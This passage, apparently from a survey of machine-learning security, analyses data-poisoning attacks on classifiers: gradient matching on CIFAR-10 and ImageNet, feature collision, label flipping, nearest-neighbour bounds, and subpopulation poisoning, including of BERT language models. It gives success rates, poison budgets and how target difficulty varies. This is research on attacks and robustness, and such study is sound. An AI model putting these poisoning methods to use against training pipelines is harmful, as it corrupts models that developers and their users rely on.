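Here g_target is the gradient of the loss on the otter labelled "Labrador", and g_poison is the sum of the loss gradients for the altered Labradors with their correct labels. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The formula leaves out the gradients' lengths because they change greatly during training.

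Hundreds of invisible changes can together have a strong effect, even if each poison contributes very little. Suppose every poison's gradient has length 1, with a component of 0.05 along the target's gradient and the rest in directions unrelated to those of the other poisons. For one poison, the cosine between its gradient and the target's is 0.05. For 500 poisons, the components along the target's gradient add up to 25, while the unrelated ones partly cancel and come to about 22, so the cosine for the combined gradient rises to about 0.75. Real poisons come from the same class and have more in common than this example assumes.

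The clean images still make up most of the training set. If 1% of the images are poisoned, a training step lowers the target's loss under the wrong label only if

0.99 × (clean gradient · g_target) + 0.01 × (poison gradient · g_target) > 0

where both gradients are averages per image. The first term is usually negative, because training on clean data teaches the network that the otter is an otter. The poison's average push along g_target therefore has to be more than 99 times as strong as the clean data's push against it. This is possible because most clean images have little bearing on the otter, so the average opposing push is weak. Geiping and colleagues measured the cosine between g_target and the gradients of whole training batches. In a poisoned run it stayed positive on average throughout training, whereas in a clean run it turned negative after an early phase.

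They prove that training lowers the target's loss under the wrong label if this cosine stays positive and the steps are small enough. The attack can still fail, because the attacker matches the gradients only for the parameters of one network he has already trained on clean data, and the match may not carry over to a new network as it trains. He also has to allow for the random shifts, crops and mirror images that developers commonly apply to training photographs. The attack succeeded 32.5% of the time when the developer used these and the attacker ignored them, and about 91% of the time when the attacker applied similar random changes while making the poison.

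On CIFAR-10, Geiping and colleagues changed pixel values in 500 of the 50,000 training images by up to 16 on the 0–255 scale and trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch. They tried ten targets, with eight new networks for each, and succeeded in 90% of the attempts. The poison lowered accuracy on other images by only about 0.1 percentage points. *MetaPoison* had a success rate of 42.5% with the same number of poisons, and feature collision had a rate of 1.25%.

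### A small share of the data, a large share of one class

Geiping and colleagues also attacked ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. They poisoned 0.05% of it, or roughly 640 images, changing each pixel value by at most 8. They then trained one new ResNet-18 for each of ten targets, and eight of the ten networks mislabelled their target. Preparing an attack took less than four hours on a graphics processor, compared with an estimated 500 days for *MetaPoison*.

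The attack on ImageNet poisoned a smaller share of the training set than the one on CIFAR-10, 0.05% rather than 1%, but slightly more images. All the poisons in one attack come from the class the attacker wants the classifier to assign to the target. On ImageNet, where an average class has about 1,280 images, the attacker altered half of that class, compared with a tenth on CIFAR-10, or 500 of 5,000 images.

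Altering half of a class would be hard for someone who can only post images online. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for the name of each CIFAR-10 class and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14 of the 100, depending on the class. They point out that an attacker who controlled a tenth of one ImageNet class would control only 0.01% of the dataset, much less than the published attacks had used.

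Geiping and colleagues also tried one attack on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model on data the customer uploads. The attacker didn't know the model's design. With 0.1% of the images poisoned and pixel changes of up to 32, the wrong label was among the model's top five predictions in all five runs, but was the top prediction in only one.

### More than one target

If each target had a separate region of feature space, an attacker could misclassify several targets by using the same amount of poison on each. Geiping and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with randomly chosen targets from the same class. The last column below is the number of targets multiplied by the success rate.

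| Targets | Poisoned images | Success rate per target | Average number misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 500 | 65% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 500 | 36% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 65% | 2.6 |
| 6 | 3,000 | 31% | 1.9 |
| 16 | 2,000 | 18% | 2.9 |

With 500 poisons per target, the success rate fell from 90% for one target to 65% for four and 31% for six. The targets must have interfered with one another, perhaps because poisons made to match several gradients at once don't match any of them well. More poison didn't help much with a single target. The success rate was 95% with 2,000 poisons and 90% with 3,000.

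In the gradient matching run with 16 targets, 2,000 poisoned images caused about three of the chosen errors. Gradient Canceling caused about 1,370 errors on the same dataset with 1,050 images. The comparison is unfair to gradient matching because Gradient Canceling's poisons didn't have to pass for lightly edited photographs, but a difference this large suggests that lowering accuracy involves more than repeating a targeted attack.

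### The same attacks under common conditions

By 2020, papers were reporting high success rates, but their experiments differed in almost every respect. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced several of the attacks with random targets and then changed one condition at a time. One of these attacks, convex polytope, arranges a few poisons so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs. A linear last layer then gives the target the same weighted average of the poisons' scores, so if it labels every poison "frog", it must label the target "frog" too.

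| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 92% | 88% |
| Pixel changes limited to 8 | 7% | 80% |
| Extractor trained on a different dataset | 16% | 100% |
| Developer's network differs from the attacker's | 4% | 16% |
| Target mirrored left to right | 7% | 40% |

Feature collision lost most of its strength under each of these changes. The original experiments had also left out the random crops and flips and used Adam instead of the simpler training method that was standard for image networks. Correcting both lowered its success rate from 92% to 51%. The last row matters for attacks on physical objects, because a photograph of the object will rarely match exactly the one the attacker planned for.

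In their benchmark, every attack has the same budget, pixel limit and randomly drawn targets. Bullseye Polytope refines the convex polytope attack by putting the target near the centre of the poisons. On the CIFAR-10 test with a frozen feature extractor and 25 poisons, it succeeded in 85% of trials when the attacker knew the extractor and in 8.5% when the attacker didn't.

For networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons, gradient matching succeeded in 26% of trials, Bullseye Polytope in 2.3% and feature collision in 1.3%. The 26% is an average over three network designs. Gradient matching succeeded in 45% of trials on ResNet-18, the design the attacker had made the poison for, but in only 8% on VGG11, an older design. The 45% is half of what Geiping and colleagues had reported for ResNet-18, probably because their main experiments allowed pixel changes twice as large and used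 only ten targets. They later raised the average on the benchmark to 41% by making the poison with six networks of all three designs.

On TinyImageNet, attacks were tested with 250 poisons, half the number of images in a class (500). Gradient matching succeeded in 32% of 25 trials and Bullseye Polytope in 44%. This difference is too small to rank the two attacks.

### Why a fixed percentage doesn't give a fixed result

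The benchmark also varies the number of poisons and the size of the training set separately. The results below are for a last layer trained on CIFAR-10 images, on top of a frozen feature extractor that the attacker knows.

| Poisons | Training images | Poisoning rate | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2,500 | 1% | 22% | 33% |
| 100 | 2,500 | 4% | 59% | 38% |
| 250 | 2,500 | 10% | 93% | 49% |
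| 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 23% | 19% |
| 250 | 25,000 | 1% | 14% | 2% |
| 500 | 50,000 | 1% | 18% | 4% |

Schwarzschild and colleagues give lower figures elsewhere for the first row, 16% and 24%, so only the large differences in this table are informative. They show that the number of poisons doesn't determine the result by itself. With 250 poisons, feature collision succeeded 93% of the time in a training set of 2,500 images but only 14% of the time in one of 25,000. The poisons could be equally close to the target in both cases, and the main difference was how much clean data they had to outweigh.

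The poisoning rate doesn't determine an attack's success either. In reproductions of the original experiments, all with 1% of the training images poisoned, convex polytope's success rate fell from 100% with 5 poisons in 500 images to 26% with 500 in 50,000, while feature collision's rose from 46% to 78%.

The different training methods may explain these opposite trends, though Schwarzschild and colleagues don't offer an explanation. In the convex polytope experiment, the developer trained only the last layer. With 500 images, that layer can probably fit all of them, including the poisons, as the dog-and-fish classifier could. With 50,000 it can't, so it may misclassify some poisons, in which case the argument about weighted averages fails. In the feature collision experiment, the developer trained the whole network. Changing the extractor can easily separate a few poisons from the target,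 but separating hundreds of varied ones is harder, so using more poisons could help the attacker even at the same poisoning rate.

In a small test, Geiping and colleagues also kept the poisoning rate constant, this time by poisoning ImageNet and then training on a random half of it, which removes clean and poisoned images in equal proportion. The attack succeeded in all five runs. When they kept only 30% of the data, it succeeded in three of five. Experiments on far larger datasets, including language models' training text, vary the number and rate of poisons over a much wider range.

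### Correctly labelled poison and mislabelled copies

The attackers in these image experiments had to keep the poisons' labels correct, which made their attacks harder. If nobody checked the labels, an attacker could add the target image itself with the wrong label. Shafahi et al. and Geiping et al. both mention this as the obvious attack for someone who controls the labels, because a large network can fit almost any training example. Neither group measured how often a single copy is enough. The network might not learn one mislabeled copy if training uses random crops or stops early, so a careful attacker would probably add several.

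The cross-entropy gradient for the labelled class is that class's probability minus 1, which shows roughly how much the restriction weakens each poison. If a network already gives a Labrador photograph a 99% probability of being a Labrador, the gradient is −0.01. If it gives the otter a 1% probability of being a Labrador, the gradient for the otter labelled "Labrador" is −0.99. One mislabelled otter therefore has about as much effect as 99 altered Labradors whose gradients align perfectly with its own, and the gradients of real altered Labradors don't align perfectly. The mislabelled otter's gradient also points in exactly the right direction at every stage of training. Geiping and colleagues note that if an attacker could change the pixels without limit, the best single poison under their objective would be the target itself.

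In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (September 2026) poisoned the training data of eight malware detectors with slightly modified, wrongly labelled copies of 60 target programs, 30 malicious and 30 harmless. The success rate below is the share of the unmodified targets that a retrained detector misclassified, averaged over the eight detectors.

| Poisons per target | Poisoning rate per target | Total poisoning rate | Average success rate |
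|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.220% | 56% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.404% | 70% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 0.955% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 1.874% | 83% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.711% | 92% |

At the lowest rate, success ranged from 23% to 85% depending on the detector. The rates per target are far below the 1% that gradient matching used on CIFAR-10, but every detector in the table was trained on the poison for all 60 targets at once. The totals are therefore the actual shares of poisoned data, and poison meant for one program may have helped the attack on another. Yang and colleagues also attacked two programs separately, one malicious and one harmless. With 0.004% of the data poisoned, four of the eight detectors misclassified the malicious program and six misclassified the harmless one. With 0.060%, all eight misclassified both.

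## Easy and hard targets on CIFAR-10

An attack with an average success rate of 80% might work four times in five on every target, or always work on four targets in five and never on the fifth. Xu and colleagues investigated how much an attack's success depends on the target. They used gradient matching, which alters correctly labelled images until their combined gradient resembles that of the target image with the wrong label. They altered 1% of CIFAR-10's training images (500 of 50,000) and trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch. They tried all nine wrong labels for each target and trained eight networks per label, each from a different random starting point.

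Pairing each of 100 target photographs of planes with each of the nine wrong labels gave 900 attacks. The average success rate was 78.94%, but results varied widely between attacks: 528 (58.67%) worked on all eight networks, 215 worked on four to seven, and 157 (17.44%) worked on three or fewer. Those 157 attacks accounted for more than half of the failures.

Xu and colleagues presented the first version of this work, *Not All Samples Are Equal*, at a 2025 NeurIPS workshop. In a September 2026 revision, they argue that researchers should judge attacks by the hardest targets, because an average over random targets hides the cases where an attack fails. They also want developers to look for their most vulnerable inputs in advance, since a targeted attack barely changes overall accuracy.

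### How reliably clean models classify the target

To predict which targets are hard, Xu and colleagues use a score called ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA). They train 100 networks on clean data and check each one's answer for the target after each of 40 passes through the data. The score is

EPA = number of correct answers / (100 × 40)

An image scores 1 if every network classifies it correctly from the first pass onwards. It scores lower if the networks learn it late, or learn it and then forget it, even if they all classify it correctly in the end.

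Three photographs of cars show how much this can matter:

| Correct answers from clean networks, out of 4,000 | EPA | Successful attacks, out of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,995 | 0.9988 | 16 (22%) |
| 2,710 | 0.6775 | 65 (90%) |
| 110 | 0.0275 | 71 (99%) |

Clean networks nearly always mislabel the third car. This still counts as an attack because the attacker could choose almost any of the nine wrong labels, whereas any one clean network gives the car only one of them.

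In the main experiment, Xu and colleagues attacked the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each of the ten classes. This took 72,000 training runs of up to 100 minutes each. The low-EPA images were much easier to attack on average. The difference was small for cats and dogs, which clean networks classify correctly only 83% and 86% of the time. Accuracy is over 90% for every other class.

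A network's confidence at the end of clean training is a poor substitute for EPA in predicting which images are easy to attack. When the attacker wanted planes labelled as birds, one group of planes had an average EPA of 0.9955 and another had 0.9249. The attack succeeded 47% of the time on the first group and 91% on the second, even though clean networks finished training slightly more confident about the second group (99.99%) than the first (99.85%).

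This fits the idea that a targeted attack has to outweigh the clean data around its target. A network will probably learn an image early if many training images resemble it and share its label. If only a few unusual images support the right label, the network may take longer to learn it, and a small amount of poison may be enough to change the result. But Xu and colleagues didn't count the training images near each target, so this evidence is indirect.

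When the developer trained only the last layer, EPA was also lower on average for targets on which attacks succeeded. In that setting, the score uses the model's confidence in the right label instead of counting correct answers. Feature collision succeeded on targets with an average score of 0.41 and failed on targets with an average of 0.73. For Bullseye Polytope, the averages were 0.59 and 0.91. Every clean model had classified all of these targets correctly at the end of training, so ordinary mistakes can't explain the difference.

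### How much less poison an easy target needs

With 500 poisoned images, gradient matching succeeds on almost any dog. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the attack on dogs with smaller budgets.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | Success, high-EPA dogs | Success, low-EPA dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 0.963 | 0.988 |
| 0.75% | 375 | 0.963 | 1.000 |
| 0.5% | 250 | 0.738 | 0.963 |
| 0.25% | 125 | 0.588 | 0.950 |
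| 0.1% | 50 | 0.263 | 0.662 |

The attack needed 125 images to succeed about 95% of the time on the low-EPA dogs and 375 on the high-EPA ones. At 1% the two groups look nearly the same only because both are close to the maximum. All the success rates match whole numbers out of 80, so each group probably had ten dogs with eight networks per dog. Eighty trials per group are enough to show a large gap at 50 images but not to measure it precisely.

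Dogs are also an easy class to attack. Even 500 poisoned images succeeded less than a quarter of the time against the car that clean networks almost never got wrong. The range of budgets across all of CIFAR-10 is therefore probably much wider than threefold, though nobody has measured how many poisoned images an attack on such a car would need.

EPA works much less well on ordinary targets than on the extremes. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, and the main experiment compared the top 5% with the bottom 5% by EPA. For randomly chosen targets, the correlation between EPA and gradient matching's success rate was −0.144, so a straight line fitted to the data would explain about 2% of the variation. That is too little for a developer to rank typical images by EPA with any confidence. The correlation may be weak because random targets have similar scores, since networks classify most CIFAR-10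 images correctly for much of their training.

The pattern also did not hold consistently on TinyImageNet. Xu and colleagues tested eight images from one class, four with the highest EPA and four with the lowest, and altered 0.05% of the training set, or 50 images. They regard the results as confirmation, but one group had an average success rate of 34% with a standard deviation of 47 points, and an average over four images means little when they differ that much.

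### Estimating the cost of a particular wrong label

EPA gives each target a single score, but the attacker's choice of wrong label also affects how often the attack succeeds. Gradient matching succeeded in 93% of attempts to get ships misclassified as the easiest wrong label and 67% of attempts with the hardest. Xu and colleagues use two further measures to predict such differences.

They call one of them the poisoning distance, δ, and it estimates how far a clean network's parameters must move before the network gives the target the wrong label. Let g_target be the gradient of the loss on the target paired with that label. The calculation tries parameters of the form

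w − m × g_target

where w is the clean network's parameters. It increases m until the network's answer changes, and then narrows the range to find the smallest m that works. That value is δ. Finding it for all nine wrong labels takes 1.3 seconds.

Calling δ a "distance" is slightly imprecise. In the published algorithm, δ is a multiple of the gradient, so the parameters move by δ times the gradient's length, and two targets with the same δ may need changes of different sizes. A smaller change may also be enough in a direction the calculation doesn't try.

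The other measure, τ, estimates how much poison would hold the network at those new parameters. The clean data's gradients no longer cancel there, so the poison has to make up the difference. Xu and colleagues take the threshold that Lu and colleagues derived for indiscriminate attacks and apply it to a network that misclassifies the target:

τ = (w_last · g_clean) / W((c − 1)/e), or zero if this is negative

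Here w_last is the last layer's weights at the new parameters, g_clean is the clean data's average gradient for those weights, and c is the number of classes. W is the same function as in the original threshold.

The paper by Xu and colleagues gives the denominator as W(c − 1/e), which can't be right. With two classes, the formula should reduce to W(1/e), or 0.278, but the printed version gives 0.76. With ten classes, it gives 1.72 instead of 1.10. This may only be a typing error, but if the calculations also used the printed formula, the published values of τ should be about 1.6 times as large.

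The next table shows the published averages as numbers of images, found by multiplying each average by 50,000. For each target class, it compares the hardest and easiest wrong labels to achieve.

| Target class | Success, hardest label | τ in images | Success, easiest label | τ in images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 57% | 119 | 74% | 95 |
| Car | 83% | 86 | 90% | 49 |
| Bird | 60% | 119 | 84% | 70 |
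| Cat | 92% | 25 | 99% | 22 |
| Deer | 86% | 111 | 99% | 59 |
| Dog | 91% | 48 | 98% | 123 |
| Frog | 83% | 99 | 98% | 79 |
| Horse | 69% | 41 | 87% | 62 |
| Ship | 67% | 168 | 93% | 116 |
| Truck | 80% | 65 | 95% | 29 |

These figures exclude 1,135 of the 9,000 pairs of image and wrong label, because at least one network trained on clean data gave the image that wrong label at the end of training.

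A harder label should have a higher τ, and it does in every class except dogs and horses. The poisoning distance also ranks the labels correctly in eight of the ten classes, all but cats and horses. Random guessing would get at least eight right about one time in 18, so this is moderate evidence for each measure. Surprisingly, counting how often clean networks gave the target each wrong label during training helps little in predicting which label is harder. The harder label was the more common mistake in six classes, the two labels tied for birds, ships and trucks, and the easier label was more common only for frogs.

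The image counts are much less reliable than the rankings. The hardest label for horses has a τ of 41 images but a success rate of 69%, while the easiest label for dogs has a τ of 123 and a success rate of 98%. τ also varies so much within each class that its standard deviation is larger than its average in every case in the table.

τ applies only to the set of parameters that the calculation happened to reach. Many other sets would give the target the same wrong label, and some may need less poison, so τ is not the minimum number of poisons needed to misclassify the target either. As with the original threshold, an attacker who has more than τ may still fail.

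The choice of constant makes the scale even less certain. The two-class constant, which fitted Lu and colleagues' results better, would make every count about four times as large. The hardest label for ships would then have a τ of about 660 images, more than the 500 that the attack used when it succeeded two times in three.

### The fewest label changes for a linear classifier

Linear classifiers are simple enough that one can at least define the minimum exactly. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues consider an attacker who can only relabel training examples in a two-class dataset. They define the minimum as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the target the label the attacker wants.

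Even this minimum is hard to compute. Gupta and colleagues prove that deciding whether fewer than a given number of changes are enough is NP-complete. A proposed set of changes is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

The proof starts from vertex cover, a problem already known to be this hard. In vertex cover, some dots are joined by lines, and the task is to pick the fewest dots that touch every line. Gupta and colleagues create a negative training example for each dot and a positive one for each line. They design the target so that a classifier can label it negative only if, for every line, the attacker has relabelled the line or a dot at one of its ends. Relabelling a line never does more than relabelling one of its dots, so finding the fewest changes is the same problem as finding the fewest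 dots that touch every line.

As printed, this argument works only for classifiers without the constant b. For example, three dots joined in a triangle need two picked dots. But a classifier with all four weights at 5 and b at −10 gives each dot a score of −5, each line +5 and the target −5, so the attacker gets the label he wants without changing anything. The argument is easily repaired by adding enough copies of an all-zero input labelled positive to the training set, because b then can't be negative unless the attacker relabels all of them.

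Since the exact minimum is infeasible to compute for large datasets, Gupta and colleagues calculate lower and upper bounds on it. For the lower bound, they split the training set at random into small parts, find the exact minimum for each part and add up the results. The true minimum can't be less than this sum because a single classifier has to serve all the parts.

For the upper bound, they give the target the label the attacker wants and add more copies of it than there are training examples. They train an ordinary linear classifier on the enlarged set, check that it gives the target that label, and count the original examples it gets wrong. If the attacker relabels exactly those examples, this classifier fits every label.

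| Dataset | Training examples | Lower bound | Upper bound | Upper bound as a share | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen-written digits, 4 and 0 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 | 0.8% | 17% |
| Letters, D and O | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38.2 | 2.9% | 55% |
| Essays | 11,678 | 0.00 | 351 | 3.0% | 22% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 | 3.2% | 33% |
| Pullovers and shirts | 10,800 | 0.01 | 1,390 | 12.9% | 98% |
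| Emo (text) | 11,678 | 560 | 2,153 | 18.4% | 97% |
| Loans | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 | 31.7% | 93% |

The bounds are averages over the test inputs. The last column shows how often the target got the desired label when Gupta and colleagues relabelled the examples behind the upper bound and trained a new classifier.

The two bounds are usually far apart. On 11 of the 15 datasets, the lower bound averaged less than one change per target. Splitting the data probably causes much of this gap. Each essay has 768 features, and a linear classifier with that many weights can usually fit any labelling of several hundred examples, so a small part of the split data needs no changes. The Emo texts also have 768 features, which makes their lower bound of 560 hard to explain.

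The definition inflates the numbers because it requires the classifier to fit every label. If the clean data contain examples that no linear classifier gets right, the attacker has to relabel them, even if they are unrelated to the target. On a set of 6,920 short film reviews, the upper bound averaged 1,758 changes, with a standard deviation of 24 between targets. The number would presumably vary more if most of those changes were specific to the target.

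An earlier method, IP-Relabel, made far fewer changes on the same reviews. It estimates how much each training example influences the prediction, which requires knowing the developer's model and loss function. It relabelled an average of 67 examples, about 1% of the training set, and the retrained classifier gave the target the desired label 61% of the time, compared with 99% for the larger set of changes. On the pen-written digits, IP-Relabel found a set of examples to relabel for only 8% of the targets.

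For those digits, the upper bound averages 11 label changes with a standard deviation of 19, so the targets vary widely. Two changes were enough to make one 0 classifiable as a 4, and some other digits needed only one. But this only means that a classifier giving the desired result exists. Training may produce a different one, which is why the relabelled digits worked in just 17% of cases.

Lower bounds from the census data also provide some evidence that targets vary in difficulty. The lower bound was zero for about 85% of the test inputs but more than 500 relabeled training examples for 5%. Under this strict definition, the attacker would have to relabel at least 0.6% of the training set for each of those hard targets.

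Gupta and colleagues also tried cleaning the training labels using each example's nearest neighbours. This raised the average number of changes needed in only two of the 15 datasets and lowered it in the others. They suggest that the changes that matter for a target may not follow the data's nearest-neighbour structure, which would be consistent with distant points being able to move a linear boundary. Cleaning may also have made the datasets easier to fit, which would reduce the number of changes unrelated to the target.

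## Groups of similar inputs and coverage of feature space

For a nearest-neighbour classifier, one can count exactly how many poisons it takes to misclassify one known input. The classifier stores the training set, finds the k stored examples closest to a new input, and gives the input their most common label. If k is 5, the attacker can add three copies of the target, all with the same wrong label. They lie at distance zero from the target, so they take three of the five places and outvote the clean examples in the other two. For any odd k, (k + 1)/2 such copies are enough if the clean set contains no exact copies of the target.

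The number of poisons needed does not depend on the size of the clean set. Three work against 5,000 clean examples or five million, and they equal 0.006% of a clean set of 50,000. Two fail if the target's three nearest clean neighbours all have the right label, because those three still vote and form the majority. However, a developer with more data may choose a larger k. With k at 223, about the square root of 50,000, the attacker needs 112 copies, or 0.2% of the clean set.

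*Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) showed that this vote among neighbours is enough to guarantee some predictions against poisoning. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the guarantees were better than those of the leading purpose-built defences at the time. But failing to prove a guarantee doesn't show that an attack exists. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2023) introduced a method that also searches for actual attacks. For most test inputs, it can either prove that the prediction is robust or find an attack that changes it.

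### From one neighbourhood to all of them

An attacker who wants every input misclassified has to win the vote in every neighbourhood. With 50,000 training examples and 10,000 test inputs, as in CIFAR-10, a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 5 collects 50,000 votes, so the average training example votes once. The attacker needs three votes on each test input, or 30,000 votes. If each poison votes about as often as the average clean example, the attacker needs about 30,000 poisons, compared with three for a single target.

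The 30,000 figure is a rough estimate, and a clever attacker could probably manage with fewer. Many test inputs lie close together, so three well-placed poisons may outvote the clean examples for several of them. High-dimensional data also tend to contain hubs, points that are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. If each poison voted on ten test inputs, the attacker would need only 3,000. Some inputs already have wrongly labelled neighbours and so need fewer than three poisons.

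An attacker who can't see the test inputs has a harder task, because he has to cover every place where one might fall. Suppose there are two classes and he scatters mislabelled examples in the same pattern as the clean data. To make the classifier wrong half the time, he needs as many mislabelled examples as clean ones. That number grows in proportion to the clean set, while the number needed to misclassify a single known target stays at three.

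### Attacks on a group of inputs

A subpopulation attack tries to make the classifier mislabel a whole group of similar inputs, including ones the attacker has never seen, without changing its other answers. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues introduced it in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) as a middle case between targeted and indiscriminate poisoning. They prove that if a learner decides each group's label only from that group's examples, an attacker can cause errors on the smallest group by adding a mislabelled copy of each of its members. The reasoning is the same as in the task with independent regions, and their experiments test how far real networks treat groups independently.

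Jagielski and colleagues chose their groups either by description, such as people of a certain race, gender and level of education, or by clustering examples in a network's feature space. For the second method, the attacker trains a network on data similar to the developer's, takes the features from its last layer, and sorts the examples into 100 clusters with a standard algorithm. He then draws examples from one cluster, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training set. He doesn't alter the inputs or see the developer's training data.

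The amount of poison is set relative to the size of the group. The figures below are percentage points of accuracy lost, averaged over the five most damaged clusters in each experiment.

| Dataset and network | Poison half the size of the group | Poison equal to the group | Poison twice the size of the group | Loss outside the group, with equal poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 16.3 | 32.7 | 48.0 | 1.4 |
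| CIFAR-10, VGG-16, all layers trained | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 | 1.3 |
| Census income, small network | 19.1 | 34.3 | 36.7 | 1.4 |
| Faces, VGG-16, last layer trained | 9.4 | 13.2 | 33.5 | 0.3 |
| Faces, VGG-16, all layers trained | 24.4 | 38.5 | 43.2 | 2.9 |
| Film reviews, BERT, last layers trained | 1.4 | 2.9 | 6.1 | −0.3 |
| Film reviews, BERT, all layers trained | 3.5 | 12.9 | 30.3 | 0.5 |

VGG-16 is an image network and BERT a language model, both already trained on other data. The face classifiers predict gender.

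The most damaged CIFAR-10 cluster lost 74 percentage points of accuracy when the attack used as many poisoned images as the cluster had members. That was 126 or 144 mislabelled images (0.5% to 0.6% of the 25,000 training images), depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. The counts for the largest attacks are less reliable, because the text gives about as many poisoned images as the group has members when there should be twice as many.

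A simple vote within each cluster doesn't reproduce these results. The correct label should still win when there are half as many poisons as clean members, yet the worst clusters lost up to 29 points on average. With twice as many poisons as clean members, the wrong label should win in every cluster, but no cluster fell to zero accuracy. The inputs within a cluster probably vary too much for a single vote to determine every member's label. Picking the five most damaged clusters after the fact also exaggerates the averages, because a cluster with few test inputs can look badly damaged by chance.

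A small loss of accuracy outside the group can mean many errors, because many more inputs lie outside it. The five clusters in the VGG-16 experiment on CIFAR-10 averaged about 181 images, or 0.7% of the training set. If such clusters make up the same share of the 10,000 test images, each attack caused about 45 extra errors inside the group and about 130 outside it. Some of the outside errors may come from ordinary variation between training runs, but the attack was clearly less confined to the group than the 62-point loss there suggests.

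### Similar to the network or similar to a person

The loss in accuracy depended heavily on how the attacker defined "similar". When Jagielski and colleagues clustered CIFAR-10 images by their pixels, the five worst-hit groups lost an average of 18.7 points, compared with 32.7 when they used the last layer of the small network. Clusters based on a different network's features worked poorly against VGG-16, with losses of about 16 points whether there were half or twice as many poisons as group members. Groups based on descriptions were also harder to attack than clusters. On the census data, with twice as many poisons as group members, the five worst-hit groups based on descriptions lost 19.5 points, while the five worst-hit clusters lost 36.7.

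These comparisons fit the idea that poison affects inputs near it in the network's feature space. They don't measure coverage directly, because the groups differed in other ways, such as how much clean data surrounded them.

Jagielski and colleagues used gradient matching to attack 30 CIFAR-10 targets at once. In 24 attacks they took the targets from a single cluster, and in another 24 they picked them at random from a single class. Every attack used 500 poisons, so the main difference was how widely the targets were spread. The poisoned models misclassified an average of 13.4% of the clustered targets and 7.2% of the scattered ones, or about four images compared with two. One attack on a cluster caused 95% of its targets to be misclassified. Excluding the best attack from each group narrows the gap to about 9.8% versus 6.2%.

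In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger networks are easier to poison in this way. They relabelled examples instead of adding them and defined every group by descriptions, such as whether a celebrity in a photograph has a beard. In their strongest attack on online comments, they mislabelled two-thirds of a group's training examples. The largest networks lost more accuracy within the poisoned groups than the smallest did, by 89% on census data, 45% on comments and 22% on celebrity photographs.

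A more flexible network can bend its decision boundary around a poisoned group without changing its predictions for other inputs. In a two-dimensional demonstration, the boundary of a logistic regression hardly moved because correctly labelled examples from neighbouring groups held it in place, while a network with two layers of 300 units moved its boundary around the poisoned group. There was a similar difference between two language models on a group of 314 non-toxic comments that mentioned Buddhism. With about 209 of the 314 training labels wrong, BERT Tiny lost 2 percentage points of accuracy on the group and the larger BERT Medium lost 82.

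Accuracy on the smallest groups fell by only about 4 points on average for comments and 9 for photographs, even at high poisoning rates. If a network decided each group's label by a vote among its members, relabelling two-thirds of them would flip a small group as easily as a large one. Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues conclude that the networks don't apply the wrong label to the rest of a small group. A likely reason is that photographs of people who share a description can lie far apart in feature space, so the network can learn the wrong labels of the training photographs without changing how it classifies a new one.

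The claim that rare inputs take little poison to attack may hold for a single rare photograph if the attacker can put the poison right next to it. A rare kind of photograph may still be hard to attack if its members are scattered, because the attacker has to put poison near each of them.

### Which groups take the most poison

*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (Rose, Suya and Evans, 2023) estimates how much poison is needed to make linear classifiers misclassify each of thousands of groups. It counts an attack as successful once the classifier mislabels at least half of the group, and it reports the number of poisons as a share of the clean training set. Requiring every member to be mislabelled would often have made the result depend on a few unusual examples.

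The attacker first picks a target classifier that gets the group wrong but fits the other clean data as well as possible. He then adds poisons one at a time, retraining after each addition. Each poison is the point whose loss under the current classifier most exceeds its loss under the target classifier. The number of poisons needed depends heavily on the choice of target. In one example, the same group took 87 poisons with one target and 647 with another. The counts are therefore upper estimates, because a better target might lower them.

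Rose and colleagues generated 1,430 datasets with two features, varying the distance between the two classes and the share of randomly assigned labels. They divided each dataset into 16 clusters and attacked the members of one class in each cluster. Nearly every group was easy to attack where the classes overlapped. In one such dataset with 2,000 training points, the hardest group they illustrate required only 70 poisoned points, or 3.5%. In a well-separated dataset, the groups they illustrate required between about 5% and 36%.

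A group's position within its class accounts for much of this range. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, an interactive article by the same researchers, shows that groups at the edge of a class are easy to attack, because the boundary can tilt to misclassify them without crossing many other points. One group in the middle of a class took more than 800 poisons, because any straight boundary that misclassified it also misclassified many of the points around it.

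The extra loss on the clean data can be turned into a minimum number of poisons. Let θ_c be the classifier trained on clean data and θ_p the one the attacker wants. Training prefers θ_p only if the poison makes up for its worse fit to the clean data. If M is the most by which the loss on one poison can be higher under θ_c than under θ_p, then, ignoring the penalty on large weights,

number of poisons ≥ (clean loss of θ_p − clean loss of θ_c) / M

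where both clean losses are totals over the training set. If misclassifying an edge group adds 60 units of loss and M is 4, the attacker needs at least 15 poisons. If misclassifying a central group of the same size adds 1,200 units, he needs at least 300.

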